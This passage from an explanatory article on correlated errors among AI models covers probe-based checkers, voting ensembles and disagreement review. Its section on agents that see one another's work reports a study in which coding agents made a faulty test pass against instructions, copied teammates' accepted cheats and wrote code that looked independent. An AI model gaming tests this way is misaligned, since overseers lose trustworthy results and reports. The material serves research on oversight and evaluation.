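A checker from a different company seems likely to make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from one family, such as two Llama models, with pairs from different families. They used a mass-mean probe, which is based on the average difference in activity between true and false claims, and a logistic probe, which fits a boundary between them.

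| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation with both probes. It lowered false agreement by less than one point with the mass-mean probe, and that reduction became indistinguishable from chance when the researchers compared only models of similar size. False agreement rose with the logistic probe because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, the logistic figure was 8.4 percent for both same-family and mixed pairs.

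Shared error is the sum of the overlap expected by chance and the overlap caused by correlation. Only about half of it depends on correlation, so even a clear fall in correlation reduced it only a little. For the mass-mean probe among the three larger families, the chance overlap was 4.9 percent of false claims within families and 5.1 percent across them, while the correlated part fell from 4.9 percent within families to 3.8 percent across them.

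False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent. Someone choosing a checker would do better to test candidate pairs on labelled cases than to rely on brand names. In Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

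Diversity helps in some settings. Chen compared a vote among different models of similar accuracy with a vote among repeated answers from the single best model. With three answers per vote, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Nogueira and colleagues also gained more from voting when the programs came from different models. But both studies compared different models with one model used repeatedly, the least diverse option. When Chen combined three models without matching their accuracy, the vote usually did worse than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

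### Agents that see one another's work

The models in these studies answered separately, but AI agents increasingly work in teams, where they can read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) uses 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, to examine how this affects cheating.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to satisfy the test and told agents to say so if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong value the test expected.

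Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so someone comparing the programs for copied text would have taken them for independent solutions.

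When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without having seen an example of cheating. A shared instruction can therefore also produce the same fault in agents that never communicate, just as a misleading sentence in a standard can lead programmers working separately to make the same mistake.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. This may be because even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

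Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude Opus copied far more than an OpenAI model did. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84, but in a related experiment 82 percent still cheated after a warning if the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

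A tester who wants agreement between agents to count as evidence should collect each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers. This prevents copying, but agents that work separately can still make the same errors, as those studied by Ron and colleagues did.

### What disagreement still catches

Correlated errors damage a vote more than they damage a search for disagreements. A vote fails when most of the models are wrong, whereas a single model that gives a different answer is enough to alert a tester. The Colombian test and Kohli's panel both provide enough detail to compare the two:

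| | Colombian law, 15 models | Kohli, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without disagreement | 100 | 319 |
| Vote wrong on these | 5 (5%) | 29 (9%) |
| Questions with disagreement | 205 | 681 |
| Vote wrong on these | 43 (21%) | 251 (37%) |

The Colombian column counts as agreements the five questions that every model missed, although the models may have chosen different wrong options. In both tests, a person who checked every disagreement would find about 90 percent of the vote's errors, but would have to check two-thirds of the questions. They could check the most evenly split questions first. Unanimous answers were more reliable than the rest, but 9 percent of them were wrong, while Kohli would have expected about 0.02 percent with independent judges.

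Comparing two models catches far fewer errors than comparing nine or fifteen, as the 40 percent figure from Gorbett and colleagues shows. They therefore also looked for errors among the claims that two models agree on. One method ranks these claims by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores and sends the least certain to a person. Of the least certain 10 percent, 23 percent were false, compared with 10 percent of all agreed claims. This method needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A classifier trained to recognise shared errors worked well on familiar data but much less well on new datasets.

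A check may do better if it draws on information the models lack. Some of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a 2024 court ruling, which Manrique and colleagues think was too recent for the models' training data. A search tool might supply a missing document, which adding more votes can't do.

People may also be less likely than models to make the same mistakes. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the 100 human answers to each question, and estimated that each panel was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate favours people, because the reference answers were the most common human choices. It also treats everyone as interchangeable, so it would miss a misunderstanding shared by people with the same training.

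Different kinds of AI models can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these graders, even with instructions meant to prevent that grader's known weaknesses. The shared errors may come from similar training or from unwritten conventions among the human graders whose marks served as the reference, but the data aren't enough to tell which.
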